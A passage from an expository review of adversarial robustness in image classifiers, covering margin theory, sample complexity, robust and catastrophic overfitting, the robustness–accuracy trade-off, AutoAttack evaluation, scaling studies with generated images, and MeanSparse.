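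Feng and Paudice's results on networks are mainly experimental and concern sharpness, the steepest curvature of the loss as the weights change. In plain training with a constant step size η, sharpness typically rises and then hovers around 2/η. When they trained four types of network on CIFAR-10 images with adversarial examples, sharpness rose at first but then tended to fall. They prove a similar contrast in a toy model with two weights and one training example. The toy model may help explain how adversarial training behaves with large steps, but it gives no bound on the margin of a real network.

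## Whether a margin at training points protects new inputs

The bounds in the last section apply to the training set, but attackers tamper with inputs that the classifier has never seen. Neural networks are much less robust on these new inputs than on their training data. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with PGD at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255). It labelled 93% of the attacked training images correctly but only 44% of the attacked test images.

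This could be because no classifier can be robust on these images, because the balls around the training images don't cover the places where test images fall, or because a robust classifier exists but training finds a different one.

### How far apart the classes are

A classifier can meet the margin constraint only if images with different labels are at least 2ε apart. Yang and colleagues checked this in four datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which covers a subset of the ImageNet classes. For each image, they measured the maximum-norm distance to the nearest training image with a different label.

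| Data set | Usual ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The table leaves out a few bad training examples, such as an SVHN image that appears twice, once labeled 1 and once labeled 5. The balls around the remaining examples never overlap. For MNIST, they would not overlap even at the ε of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used.

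Yang and colleagues prove that an accurate and robust classifier exists when classes are separated. Suppose any two possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier measures the distance from an input to the closest possible input in each class and picks the nearest class. If an attacker moves an input by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the label stays right. These distances change gradually as the input moves, so the classifier's scores don't need to change steeply.

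This rule uses the distance to every possible member of a class, including images that nobody has collected, but a defender can only measure distances to the training images. The theorem therefore shows that a good classifier exists without showing how to find it.

The measured distances are also weaker evidence than they look. Yang and colleagues gave the images random labels and measured again. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance was 0.125 between training images and 0.098 between test and training images, both still above the threshold of 0.062. MNIST also stayed above its threshold. Classes can therefore be separated by more than the threshold even when their labels follow no pattern that a method could learn to predict for new images. In the maximum norm, two images are far apart if a single pixel differs a lot, which is true of almost any two photographs.

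In another experiment, Yang and colleagues trained networks on the test images too. Robust accuracy on those images reached at least 99.9% on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. So standard networks can represent a function that is robust around all these images at once, but again this does not show whether training on the training images alone can find it.

Human vision is probably better evidence that a robust classifier exists, because people still easily recognise many of the images that fool current classifiers (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*).

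However, a robust classifier may need a larger network than an ordinary one. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, illustrate this with two classes on concentric circles. In the plane, a ReLU network's decision boundary consists of straight segments. If the circles have radii 1 and 3, a triangle fits between them, so three segments are enough for perfect clean accuracy. With a Euclidean ε of 0.9, the boundary must stay between radii 1.9 and 2.1, which takes eight segments. With ε = 0.99, it takes 23. For spheres in d dimensions, they prove that the number of linear pieces can grow exponentially with d. This fits Mądry and colleagues' failure to train small networks against PGD.

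### Whether training balls reach test inputs

A margin at a training point partly protects nearby inputs. If the margin is m and a new input with the same label lies at distance s, the new input has a margin of at least m − s. With m = ε, the constraint therefore helps only inputs less than ε from a training point, and it guarantees even those a margin of only ε − s.

On CIFAR-10, hardly any test images can lie inside a training ball. In the random-label measurements, the average distance from a test image to the nearest training image with a different random label was 0.475, or 15 times the usual ε. About nine in ten training images have a different random label from any given test image, so the distance to the nearest training image of any kind must be nearly as large. The margin constraint by itself guarantees nothing about test images outside the balls, so the 44% robust accuracy must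 come from how the network generalizes beyond them.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell model adversarial training as a learner that gives the right label inside a ball around each training point and may give any label elsewhere. They ask how many training points a defender would need if these balls were the only protection. They assume that the inputs of each class form a smooth k-dimensional surface in a space of d features. An attacker can start from any point on the surface and leave it in any of the remaining d − k directions.

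The main example has two parallel flat sheets at a Euclidean distance of 2, so the balls can have a radius of at most 1. Suppose a test point lies at distance s along the sheet from the nearest training point, and the attacker moves it straight off the sheet by ε. By Pythagoras, it ends up √(s² + ε²) from the training point. It is still inside the ball if

s ≤ √(1 − ε²).

Compare the rule that copies the label of the nearest training point. The attacked point is at least 2 − ε from anything on the other sheet, so this rule is right whenever √(s² + ε²) is smaller than that, which works out as

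s < 2√(1 − ε).

With ε = 0.5, the ball-based learner needs a training point within 0.87 of every place on the sheet, while the nearest-neighbour rule needs one within 1.41. These distances differ by a factor of 1.63, which compounds with each dimension of the sheet, so the ball-based learner needs about 2.7 times as many training points on a two-dimensional sheet and about 18,000 times as many on a 20-dimensional one.

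The nearest-neighbour rule does better because each training point's Voronoi cell, the region closer to it than to any other training point, stretches far off the sheet when the training points are dense. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) therefore uses these cells in place of the balls.

To test the theory, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks with PGD at ε = 1 on a grid of 450 points from two such sheets, then tested them at the centres of the grid squares. Attacks with budgets below 1 still succeeded, and the budget needed fell as the number of off-sheet directions grew. Training on 1,682 or 6,498 points made the networks more robust, but still less robust than the nearest-neighbour rule with 450 points, which made no errors.

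The MNIST comparison is less convincing. At ε = 0.5 in the maximum norm, the nearest-neighbour rule classified 78% of the attacked images correctly and a PGD-trained network classified none correctly. But the attack targeted the network, and a separate attack designed for the nearest-neighbour rule fooled that rule too. An attacker with ε = 0.5 can also turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can be robust at that ε.

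The theorem describes what the margin constraint guarantees, not what a trained network will do, because real networks don't behave arbitrarily outside the balls. It suggests training with a radius larger than the attack budget ε, since a ball of radius ε covers the full budget only at the training point itself. In practice, Schmidt and colleagues found that the largest training budget they tried gave the best robust accuracy for almost every test budget. The training budget can't be raised indefinitely, as Ding and colleagues' failed run at 24/255 shows.

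### How many examples robust learning needs

Schmidt and colleagues study the same problem statistically. In their model, each input has d features. Feature i has an average of +θᵢ for plus inputs and −θᵢ for minus inputs, with independent Gaussian noise in every feature of every input. The learner doesn't know the averages.

Suppose an input has 10,000 features, each averaging +1 for the plus class and −1 for the minus class, with noise of standard deviation 6. A simple learner multiplies each training input by its label and averages the results to get its weights. The formula for linear classifiers gives the exact worst case in the maximum norm, and the accuracies are roughly as follows.

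| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 20% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 86% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

With one training example, each weight is 1 plus an error of typical size 6. On an ordinary input these errors mostly cancel, because they are unrelated to the noise in that input. But the attacker shifts every feature against the sign of its weight, so the errors add up. The average score is about 10,000, and the attack lowers it by about 24,000. Averaging more examples shrinks the errors until the attacker can no longer exploit them.

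If the noise is at most a small multiple of d^(1/4), one example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. For robust accuracy at a fixed ε, the number of examples needed grows like ε²√d, apart from a logarithmic factor.

No learning algorithm can avoid this. The proof assumes that the class averages are drawn at random. After seeing the training examples, the best guess for the plus average is some vector z, and for the minus average it is −z. If no entry of z exceeds ε in size, the attacker can subtract z from every plus input and add it to every minus input. The two classes then look identical to anyone who knows only the training examples, so every classifier is wrong half the time on average. The attacker doesn't need to know which classifier the defender chose.

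The result depends heavily on the kind of data. In a second model, every feature is +1 or −1 and only slightly more likely than not to match its class. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, and one example is enough again. Nearly all MNIST pixels are black or white, and adding such a rounding step to a network greatly reduced the number of images it needed. The same step made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10.

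Experiments on real images are qualitatively consistent with the theory. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did as the training set grew. On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues' network fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly but reached only 47% robust accuracy on test images, with about 87% clean accuracy. They suspect that CIFAR-10 may be too small for robust training of a standard network.

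Bertolace and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that robust learning needs about as many examples as ordinary learning. They limit the robust error on new inputs by a sum of terms for the flexibility of the classifier type, the luck of the sample, and the average over the training points of

max{0, 2 − m/ε}.

Here m is a guaranteed minimum for the point's margin, equal to its score divided by the fastest rate at which scores can change. A training point with m = 2ε adds nothing, while one with m = ε adds 1. If every point has m = ε, the limit on the error rate exceeds 100%. A classifier whose guaranteed margins only just meet the margin constraint therefore has no guarantee for new inputs. It needs guaranteed margins closer to 2ε.

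The two results are compatible. For linear classifiers, the number of examples in Bertolace and colleagues' bound grows with the square of the size of the inputs. In the Gaussian model, the noise grows as d^(1/4), so the bound also grows roughly as √d.

### When the robust classifier is outside the chosen type

A defender normally fixes a type of classifier, such as networks of one design, and picks the member that does best on the training set. In ordinary learning, this works for any type with a finite VC dimension, given enough examples. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that members of the type can label in every possible way.

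Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, prove that robust learning can fail when the learner must return a classifier of a fixed type. They construct a type with a VC dimension of at most 1 on which every such "proper" learner fails, however many examples it gets, even when some classifier of that type is perfectly robust.

In a small version of this example, 300 points are all labelled plus, and the balls around them don't overlap. Each classifier of this type labels everything plus except for a single point in each of 100 balls, which it labels minus. There is one classifier for every choice of 100 balls, and no two classifiers share a minus point. Only 200 of the 300 points occur in practice, so the classifier whose minus points lie in the other 100 balls is perfectly robust on those 200.

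A learner that has seen 100 of these points can choose a classifier with no flaws in those balls. Its 100 flaws must then be in the other 200 balls, and the learner can't tell which of those balls belong to points that occur. On average, 50 of the flawed balls do, so an attacker succeeds on 25% of inputs, even though clean accuracy is 100% and the robust loss on the training set is zero. A learner with more examples would solve this version, so Montasser and colleagues combine infinitely many versions of increasing size.

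A learner can avoid this problem by returning a classifier outside the type. Since no two of these classifiers share a flaw, a majority vote among any three of them labels every point plus. Montasser and colleagues prove that a suitable majority vote works for every type with finite VC dimension and every set of permitted changes. The number of examples in their bound can be exponential in the VC dimension, though for linear classifiers it grows only roughly with the square of that dimension. Their procedure also requires exact robust fits to many subsets of the training data, which nobody can compute for large networks.

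Real networks probably don't have hidden, isolated flaws of this contrived kind, and a large network can compute a majority vote of smaller ones. So the theorem doesn't imply that adversarial training of networks must fail. But it rules out a general proof that a low robust loss on the training set carries over to new inputs whenever the VC dimension is finite.

### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, practitioners can usually keep training a network long after it fits the training set without losing test accuracy. But in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that after a certain point in adversarial training, further training substantially lowered the robust loss on training images but raised it on test images.

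The simplest remedy is to stop early. On CIFAR-10 with a Euclidean budget of 128/255, using an earlier version of the network instead of the final one raised robust accuracy from 68.9% to 71.6%. The overfitting seemed closely tied to the schedule on which training reduces its step size. (A defender should choose the stopping point with images kept aside for the purpose, since choosing it on the test set makes the reported accuracy too high.)

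With early stopping, the original PGD method matched the best methods of the time. This is a reason to distrust comparisons between methods trained with and without early stopping. Some of the apparent progress from new objectives may have come from this difference.

Yang and colleagues report that Rice and colleagues tried several other standard remedies and that only early stopping helped. Yang and colleagues also tested dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training to discourage memorisation. The table gives percentage robust accuracy under 10-step PGD, with the training figures calculated from the gaps Yang and colleagues report.

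| Data set and training | Dropout | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | no | 93.5 | 43.5 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | yes | 87.1 | 43.1 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES (β = 6) | no | 91.2 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES (β = 6) | yes | 78.8 | 52.3 |
| SVHN, TRADES (β = 3) | no | 87.7 | 54.4 |
| SVHN, TRADES (β = 3) | yes | 70.3 | 62.4 |

Dropout always narrowed the performance gap between training and test images, but for PGD training on CIFAR-10 this was only because the network did worse on the training images. The gains for TRADES are larger, though each figure comes from a single training run.

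Gaps this large also undermine Robey and colleagues' guarantee for DALE, which assumes that the robust loss on the training data predicts the loss on new data. Yang and colleagues note that limiting how fast a linear classifier's score can change leads to a larger margin and better results on new inputs, but in their neural networks the same limit went with larger gaps.

Too few training examples would explain robust overfitting, as Schmidt and colleagues' results suggest. Another possible cause is the attack's target. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* has a chapter that recasts adversarial training as a non-zero-sum game, in which the attacker and the defender optimise different quantities. The defender still minimises the loss at the attacked input x*, but x* is now the input in the ε-ball that maximises

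(highest score of any wrong class) − (score of the correct class).

This is a bilevel problem, because the defender's objective depends on the solution of a separate maximisation.

A three-class example shows how the two attacks differ. Suppose one permitted change to an input gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and the two wrong classes 0.30 each, while another gives the correct class 0.45 and one wrong class 0.55. The usual attack maximises the loss, −log of the correct class's probability, so it selects the first change (0.92 against 0.80), although that input still gets the right label. The new attack selects the second change, which flips the label. The chapter reports roughly the same robustness as ordinary adversarial training, without the late decline on test images. The new attack may therefore make training more stable, but it has not closed the gap between training and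 test images.

### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

PGD training also lowers clean accuracy, which fell from 93.8% to 83.5% in Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that some loss may be inherent, and prove that it is for a simple model of the data.

The model has one strong feature, which usually equals the label (+1 or −1), and many weak features, whose averages differ slightly between the classes. Suppose the strong feature is right 95% of the time, and there are 1,000 weak features with averages of +0.1 or −0.1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. Adding up the weak features gives the right label 99.9% of the time. But an attacker with a maximum-norm ε of 0.2 can move every weak feature's average from +0.1 to −0.1, which reduces this classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that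 uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

There is no good compromise between them. To reach 99% clean accuracy, a classifier must be right on at least four-fifths of the inputs whose strong feature is wrong, which means following the weak features in those cases. The attack makes ordinary inputs look exactly like these cases, where the strong and weak features indicate different classes. The classifier therefore gets at least four-fifths of the ordinary inputs wrong under attack, and its robust accuracy is at most 19%.

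More data doesn't help, because the argument applies even to a defender who knows the distribution exactly. *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) makes this point and adds a variation in which the most accurate classifier is 94.4% accurate, while a robust one is 88.0% accurate with or without an attack.

Yang and colleagues reply that image classes differ from those in the model. In the model, any input could belong to either class, because the strong feature can be wrong and Gaussian noise is unbounded. The proof also requires ε to be at least twice the average of the weak features. In the image collections they measured, classes are separated by much more than 2ε, and they conclude that current training methods cause the loss of accuracy.

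Their theorem is correct, but we can't tell from the measured distances which description fits real images. If we drew about 30,000 inputs from each class of the model above, the closest pair with different labels would typically be about 3.3 apart, more than 16 times ε. These classes look very well separated by the distance test because the noise keeps individual inputs far apart, but the two distributions overlap and the trade-off still holds.

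The disagreement is about whether some images can be classified correctly only from many weak cues that an attacker can erase within ε. Judging by human vision, few images are like this at 8/255, which favours Yang and colleagues. However, a network with limited data may rely on such cues because they are easier to learn than robust ones. If this reliance causes the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, more training images should raise both, whereas a trade-off in the data itself would remain however many images the defender collected.

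## Robust accuracy on image benchmarks

Researchers have now trained networks on hundreds of millions of images, and both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 have risen. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network correctly labels 87.1% of ordinary test images and 44.0% of attacked ones at ε = 8/255. For the most robust network in a leaderboard survey of July 2026, the corresponding figures are 93.6% and 75.3%. Measured robust accuracy also depends on the attack used in testing, because a weak attack makes any network look robust.

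### How testers measure robustness

Measuring robust accuracy requires a data set, a norm, a perturbation budget ε and an attack. The most common choice is the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the maximum norm and ε = 8/255. The tester attacks every image that the network labels correctly and counts how many keep their label. If the network labels 9,368 images correctly and the attack changes the labels of 1,997 of them, 7,371 are still correct and robust accuracy is 73.7%.

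The tester also has to decide what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker sees only the network's outputs, or must create altered images on a different network and hope they also fool the target. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 46% accurate against white-box attacks and 64% against black-box ones.

A failed attack doesn't prove that a network is robust, because the search may have missed an adversarial example. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, explain one way a search can fail on a network that is not robust at all. PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which is

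(p_y − 1)·∇z_y + Σ p_i·∇z_i, summed over the wrong classes i,

where z_i is the network's score for class i, p_i is the probability it assigns to that class, and y is the correct class. If the network is almost certain of the correct class, p_y is close to 1, every p_i is close to 0, and the whole gradient nearly vanishes.

A network can become much more certain without becoming more robust. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one's score is higher by 5, so the wrong class has a probability of 0.0067. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves every label the same, but the lead is now 500 and the wrong class has a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷. In 32-bit arithmetic that rounds to zero, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays at its starting point. Croce and Hein found nearly this situation in a published CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. Almost every entry of its gradient was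 zero, and PGD hardly worked until they divided the scores by a constant.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a suite called AutoAttack, which runs with the same settings on every network, so that testers can't weaken it by tuning it badly:

- **APGD on the usual loss.** This version of PGD chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if its best result has stopped improving, and continues from the best point so far.
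- **APGD on a loss that ignores scale.** The loss is described below.
- **FAB.** This attack looks for the smallest change that flips the label.
- **Square Attack.** This black-box attack searches at random, using up to 5,000 queries to the network and no gradients.

The second loss is

−(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. With scores of 500, 300 and 100, the loss is still −0.5, so multiplying the scores no longer hides the gradient. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss that targets nine wrong classes in turn.

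Croce and Hein ran the suite of four attacks on 49 networks from recent papers, excluding defences that use randomness. They counted an image as robust only if the network classified it correctly under all four attacks. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had claimed for all but one network, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and by more than 30 for eight. For the remaining network, the measured and claimed figures differed by 0.03 points. Its developers had tested it with 180 restarts of a 200-step PGD attack.

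The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255 or 0.031, which are nearly equal. Besides Atzmon and colleagues' network, it includes one by Xiao and colleagues and one by Pang and colleagues. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Clean accuracy | APGD, usual loss | APGD, scale-free loss | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, 2017 | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
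| TRADES | 84.9 | 55.3 | 53.1 | 59.4 | 53.1 | 56.4 |
| MMA | 84.4 | 50.1 | 41.7 | 55.5 | 41.4 | 47.2 |
| Atzmon | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Xiao | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |
| Pang | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |

PGD training and TRADES each lost about three points of robust accuracy. Pang and colleagues' network looked the most robust under APGD with the usual loss, but its accuracy fell to zero when APGD used a different loss. On Xiao and colleagues' network, random search did better than either gradient attack, which suggests that the network's gradients point in directions that don't help an attacker. FAB did not change any of that network's predicted labels.

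MMA training also trails PGD training by less in this table than in the figures that Wang and colleagues collected. The gap under AutoAttack was more than nine points in their figures and is 2.6 points here, although the networks being compared again differ in more than their training method.

AutoAttack still gives only an upper estimate of robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein recommend it as the minimum test for a new defence. The estimate is close on one MNIST network, where a proof method guarantees the correct label for 93.32% of the test images and AutoAttack leaves 93.96% correctly classified. Unusually, that network was trained to be easy to verify. Testing a defence with unusual components may require an attack designed for them.

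A recent comparison shows how much the choice of attack still matters. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, tested several small modules that defenders can insert into a network. Their own module, A3, rescales the network's internal signals. CAS, an older one, suppresses the channels that seem most vulnerable. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against PGD at ε = 8/255 and got these percentages:

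| Network | Clean accuracy | One-step attack | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No module | 85.0 | 57.0 | 49.1 | 44.3 |
| With CAS | 82.5 | 56.8 | 50.0 | 43.4 |
| With A3 | 84.4 | 62.4 | 58.7 | 47.3 |

A3's gain shrinks from 9.5 points under PGD to 3.0 under AutoAttack, while the gain from CAS becomes a loss. On PGD results alone, CAS would therefore rank above the plain network.

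*RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard that records each network's clean accuracy and its accuracy under AutoAttack. This makes results from different groups comparable, at least for the norms and budgets the leaderboard covers.

### The first results

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit classifier against the one-step attack, which reduced its error rate under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its error rate was 19.6% on images altered to attack an ordinary network of the same kind. The ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of the images altered to attack the adversarially trained one.

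Adversarial training also slightly improved clean accuracy on MNIST. In the first version, the error rate on ordinary digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. A later version averaged 0.78% error over five runs, against 1.14% for the same kind of network without adversarial training. However, the robustness figure came from the same weak attack that the network had trained on.

Mądry and colleagues trained and tested networks with PGD, and reported robust accuracy of 89% on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and 46% on CIFAR-10. They published the networks and invited others to attack them. AutoAttack later reduced the figures to 88.5% and 44.0%, so these early claims held up much better than many later ones.

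They also conjectured that a network trained to resist PGD would resist every attack that relies only on gradients. This was nearly right for their own CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy is 44.8% under APGD on the usual loss and 44.0% under all four attacks together. The MMA row shows that it is not a safe assumption for networks trained in other ways.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Training with a one-step attack takes only about twice as long as ordinary training, so it is much faster than PGD training. But the network can suddenly lose its resistance to stronger attacks as it learns to resist the one-step attack. For example, Mądry and colleagues' network had 95.1% accuracy under the one-step attack and 0% under PGD.

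Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. It differs from the robust overfitting described in the last section, where robustness on test images declines gradually over a long training run. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) shows a run with ε = 16/255 that collapsed in its ninth epoch, even though the one-step attack started from a random point each time.

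A toy example shows how a network can fool the one-step attack. Suppose the score after a move of length t in the attack direction is

s(t) = 1 − 6t + 7t²,

and the budget is 1. At t = 0, the score is 1 and falling steeply, so the attack moves the full distance to t = 1. But the score there is 2, higher than at the start, so training finds nothing to correct. PGD with steps of 0.1 reaches t = 0.4, where the score is −0.28 and the label has flipped.

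Lin uses the term "abnormal adversarial examples" for training examples on which the one-step attack backfires in this way. Training on them distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more of them. This feedback may explain why the collapse is so abrupt.

Lin's thesis covers three remedies published in 2023 and 2024. The first adds a penalty that discourages abnormal examples from forming. The second perturbs each layer's weights by a different amount during training, to break up shortcuts that defeat the one-step attack without making the network robust. The third treats ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting as versions of the same problem and tries to stop the network from memorising particular training patterns too strongly.

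One-step training doesn't always collapse. Wong and colleagues used it, with a random start, to train a CIFAR-10 network for ε = 8/255. Croce and Hein measured the network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 43.2%, close to the 44.0% of the original PGD-trained network. But a defender who tracks only the one-step attack will mistake a collapse for an improvement, so one-step training needs regular checks with PGD.

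### More images, larger networks and more compute

In Croce and Hein's 2020 comparison, the best CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255 had 59.5% robust accuracy. Carmon and colleagues had trained it with extra images. Networks that used neither extra images nor pre-training on another data set reached at most 53.4%.

Researchers then turned to generative models, which learn from existing images how to produce new ones. By 2023, Zekai Wang and colleagues had reached 70.7% robust accuracy with generated images, and Peng and colleagues had raised this to 71.1% by changing the network's design.

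Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, set out to measure how much further this approach could go. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generators of different quality. To measure quality they used FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images, which ranged from 1.65 for the best generator to 35.54 for the worst. They trained with TRADES and a ten-step attack, then fitted the test loss with a formula:

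loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants, though B and E depend on image quality. As the network and the data set grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and the predicted loss approaches E. Bartoldson and colleagues tested the formula on images from two generators that they had left out of the fit, and it predicted the losses accurately.

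Fits like this also show how to divide a computing budget between network size and training images. With high-quality images (an FID of 1.76), one of these fits suggests that a defender with ten times as much compute should use a network about 3.6 times as large and 2.7 times as many images. With the worst images, the factors are 5.4 and 1.9, because extra images of poor quality add less.

Earlier groups had used networks that were too large for the amount of data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute as the 70.7% network, which had 267 million weights, to train one with 79 million weights that reached 71.6%. Their best network used more compute, processed 500 million images, and reached 73.7% robust and 93.7% clean accuracy. Another, trained entirely on generated images, reached 71.7% robust and 93.3% clean accuracy.

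These results bear on the last section's question of whether robustness must reduce accuracy. Clean accuracy rose by more than six points over the 2017 network while robust accuracy rose by almost 30, so a trade-off built into the images can't explain most of the original loss of clean accuracy. We can't attribute the whole gain to data, though, because the networks and training methods changed too. The generators also learned from the original CIFAR-10 images, so part of their benefit may come from making fuller use of the same photographs.

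### A ceiling near 90%

The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, even with unlimited compute and perfect generated images. Reaching the robust accuracy that Bartoldson and colleagues estimate for people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 current graphics processors. Training their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations. The prediction therefore extrapolates across nearly nine orders of magnitude, and it assumes that the training method does not improve.

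Bartoldson and colleagues then looked for a reason the ceiling should be below 100%. Under AutoAttack, their best network mislabelled 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, labelled the attacked versions of these images. The three people then labelled the originals. On average, they were 25 percentage points less accurate on the attacked versions.

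Assuming people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. GPT-4's would be 85.3%.

Bartoldson and colleagues call an attacked image valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network, because the attack had apparently produced a recognisable object of another class. The rest were mostly too ambiguous to recognise. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 7,371 out of 9,273, or 79.5%.

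The invalid images are a problem for the margin constraint, which assumes that a small change never alters what the image shows. If a change of at most 8/255 turns a picture of a horse into a picture of a deer, a network that obeys the constraint must classify the deer as a horse. Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that attacks during training create such images too, so some adversarial training probably uses wrong labels.

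The study also weakens the case that a classifier could be perfectly robust at this budget. Yang and colleagues showed that real images with different labels are far apart, but their finding doesn't cover the altered images an attack can produce. Judging by the 727 invalid images, an attack within the usual budget can make about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images no longer recognizable as their original class. Such images explain only part of why robust accuracy is still near 75%, but they do make 100% an unrealistic target.

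The exact percentage is uncertain because only three people were tested, all of whom worked on the project, and they saw only images designed to fool one network. An earlier study that Bartoldson and colleagues cite found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. If that pattern continues, attacks on better networks will produce more invalid images. The agreement between the two estimates near 90% may therefore be partly a coincidence.

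### MeanSparse

The leader in the July 2026 survey adds a small modification to Bartoldson and colleagues' best network after training. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) remove small variations around a signal's average because they reason that these variations carry little information about the class but an attacker can still exploit them.

Their method freezes the weights of an adversarially trained network and passes the training set through it once. For every channel, a group of signals that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image, it records the mean μ and the standard deviation σ. It then inserts the following rule before each activation function, such as a ReLU:

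- if a signal is within α·σ of μ, replace it with μ;
- otherwise, leave it alone.

Suppose μ = 0.2, σ = 0.5 and α = 0.2, so the rule acts on signals between 0.1 and 0.3. If an attack moves a signal from 0.22 to 0.28, the next layer receives 0.2 in both cases and the attack has no effect. Amini and colleagues try several values of α and keep the one that gives the most robustness without noticeably reducing clean accuracy.

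Under AutoAttack, this raised the best robust accuracy from 73.7% to 75.3% on CIFAR-10, from 42.7% to 44.8% on CIFAR-100, and from 59.6% to 62.1% on ImageNet (at 4/255). On CIFAR-10 with a Euclidean budget of 0.5, it rose from 85.0% to 87.3%. These gains required almost no extra computation.

Part of the gain may come from making the network harder to attack with gradients. Inside the band, the rule's output is constant, so its gradient is zero. Amini and colleagues say they add the rule after training because a network could not learn through it. Three of AutoAttack's four attacks also need these gradients. The rule also creates a jump at the edge of the band. In the example, a signal of 0.29 becomes 0.20, while one of 0.31 stays at 0.31, so an attacker who pushes a signal across the edge changes the output more than they could without the rule.

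This concern has a precedent in k-WTA, an earlier defence that kept only a network's strongest signals. Gonçalves and colleagues note that its apparent robustness came partly from such hidden gradients. A suitable test for MeanSparse would compute the gradients as if the rule were absent, then run the altered images through the complete network. MeanSparse gained only 1.6 points on CIFAR-10, so even a modestly stronger attack could change the ranking.

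### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robustness usually compare a new network with earlier robust ones, so readers can't see how much clean accuracy the defender has given up. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinary classifiers, and matches 184 of them to an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. The table gives its averages and the figures for the most robust network in each group. The gaps are in percentage points, and everything else except ε and the number of networks is a percentage.

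| Data set, norm and ε | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap to matched ordinary network | Most robust: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 7.59 | 93.6 / 75.28 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 3.50 | 95.5 / 87.28 |
| CIFAR-100, maximum, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 17.47 | 75.1 / 44.78 |
| ImageNet, maximum, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 8.52 | 78.8 / 62.12 |

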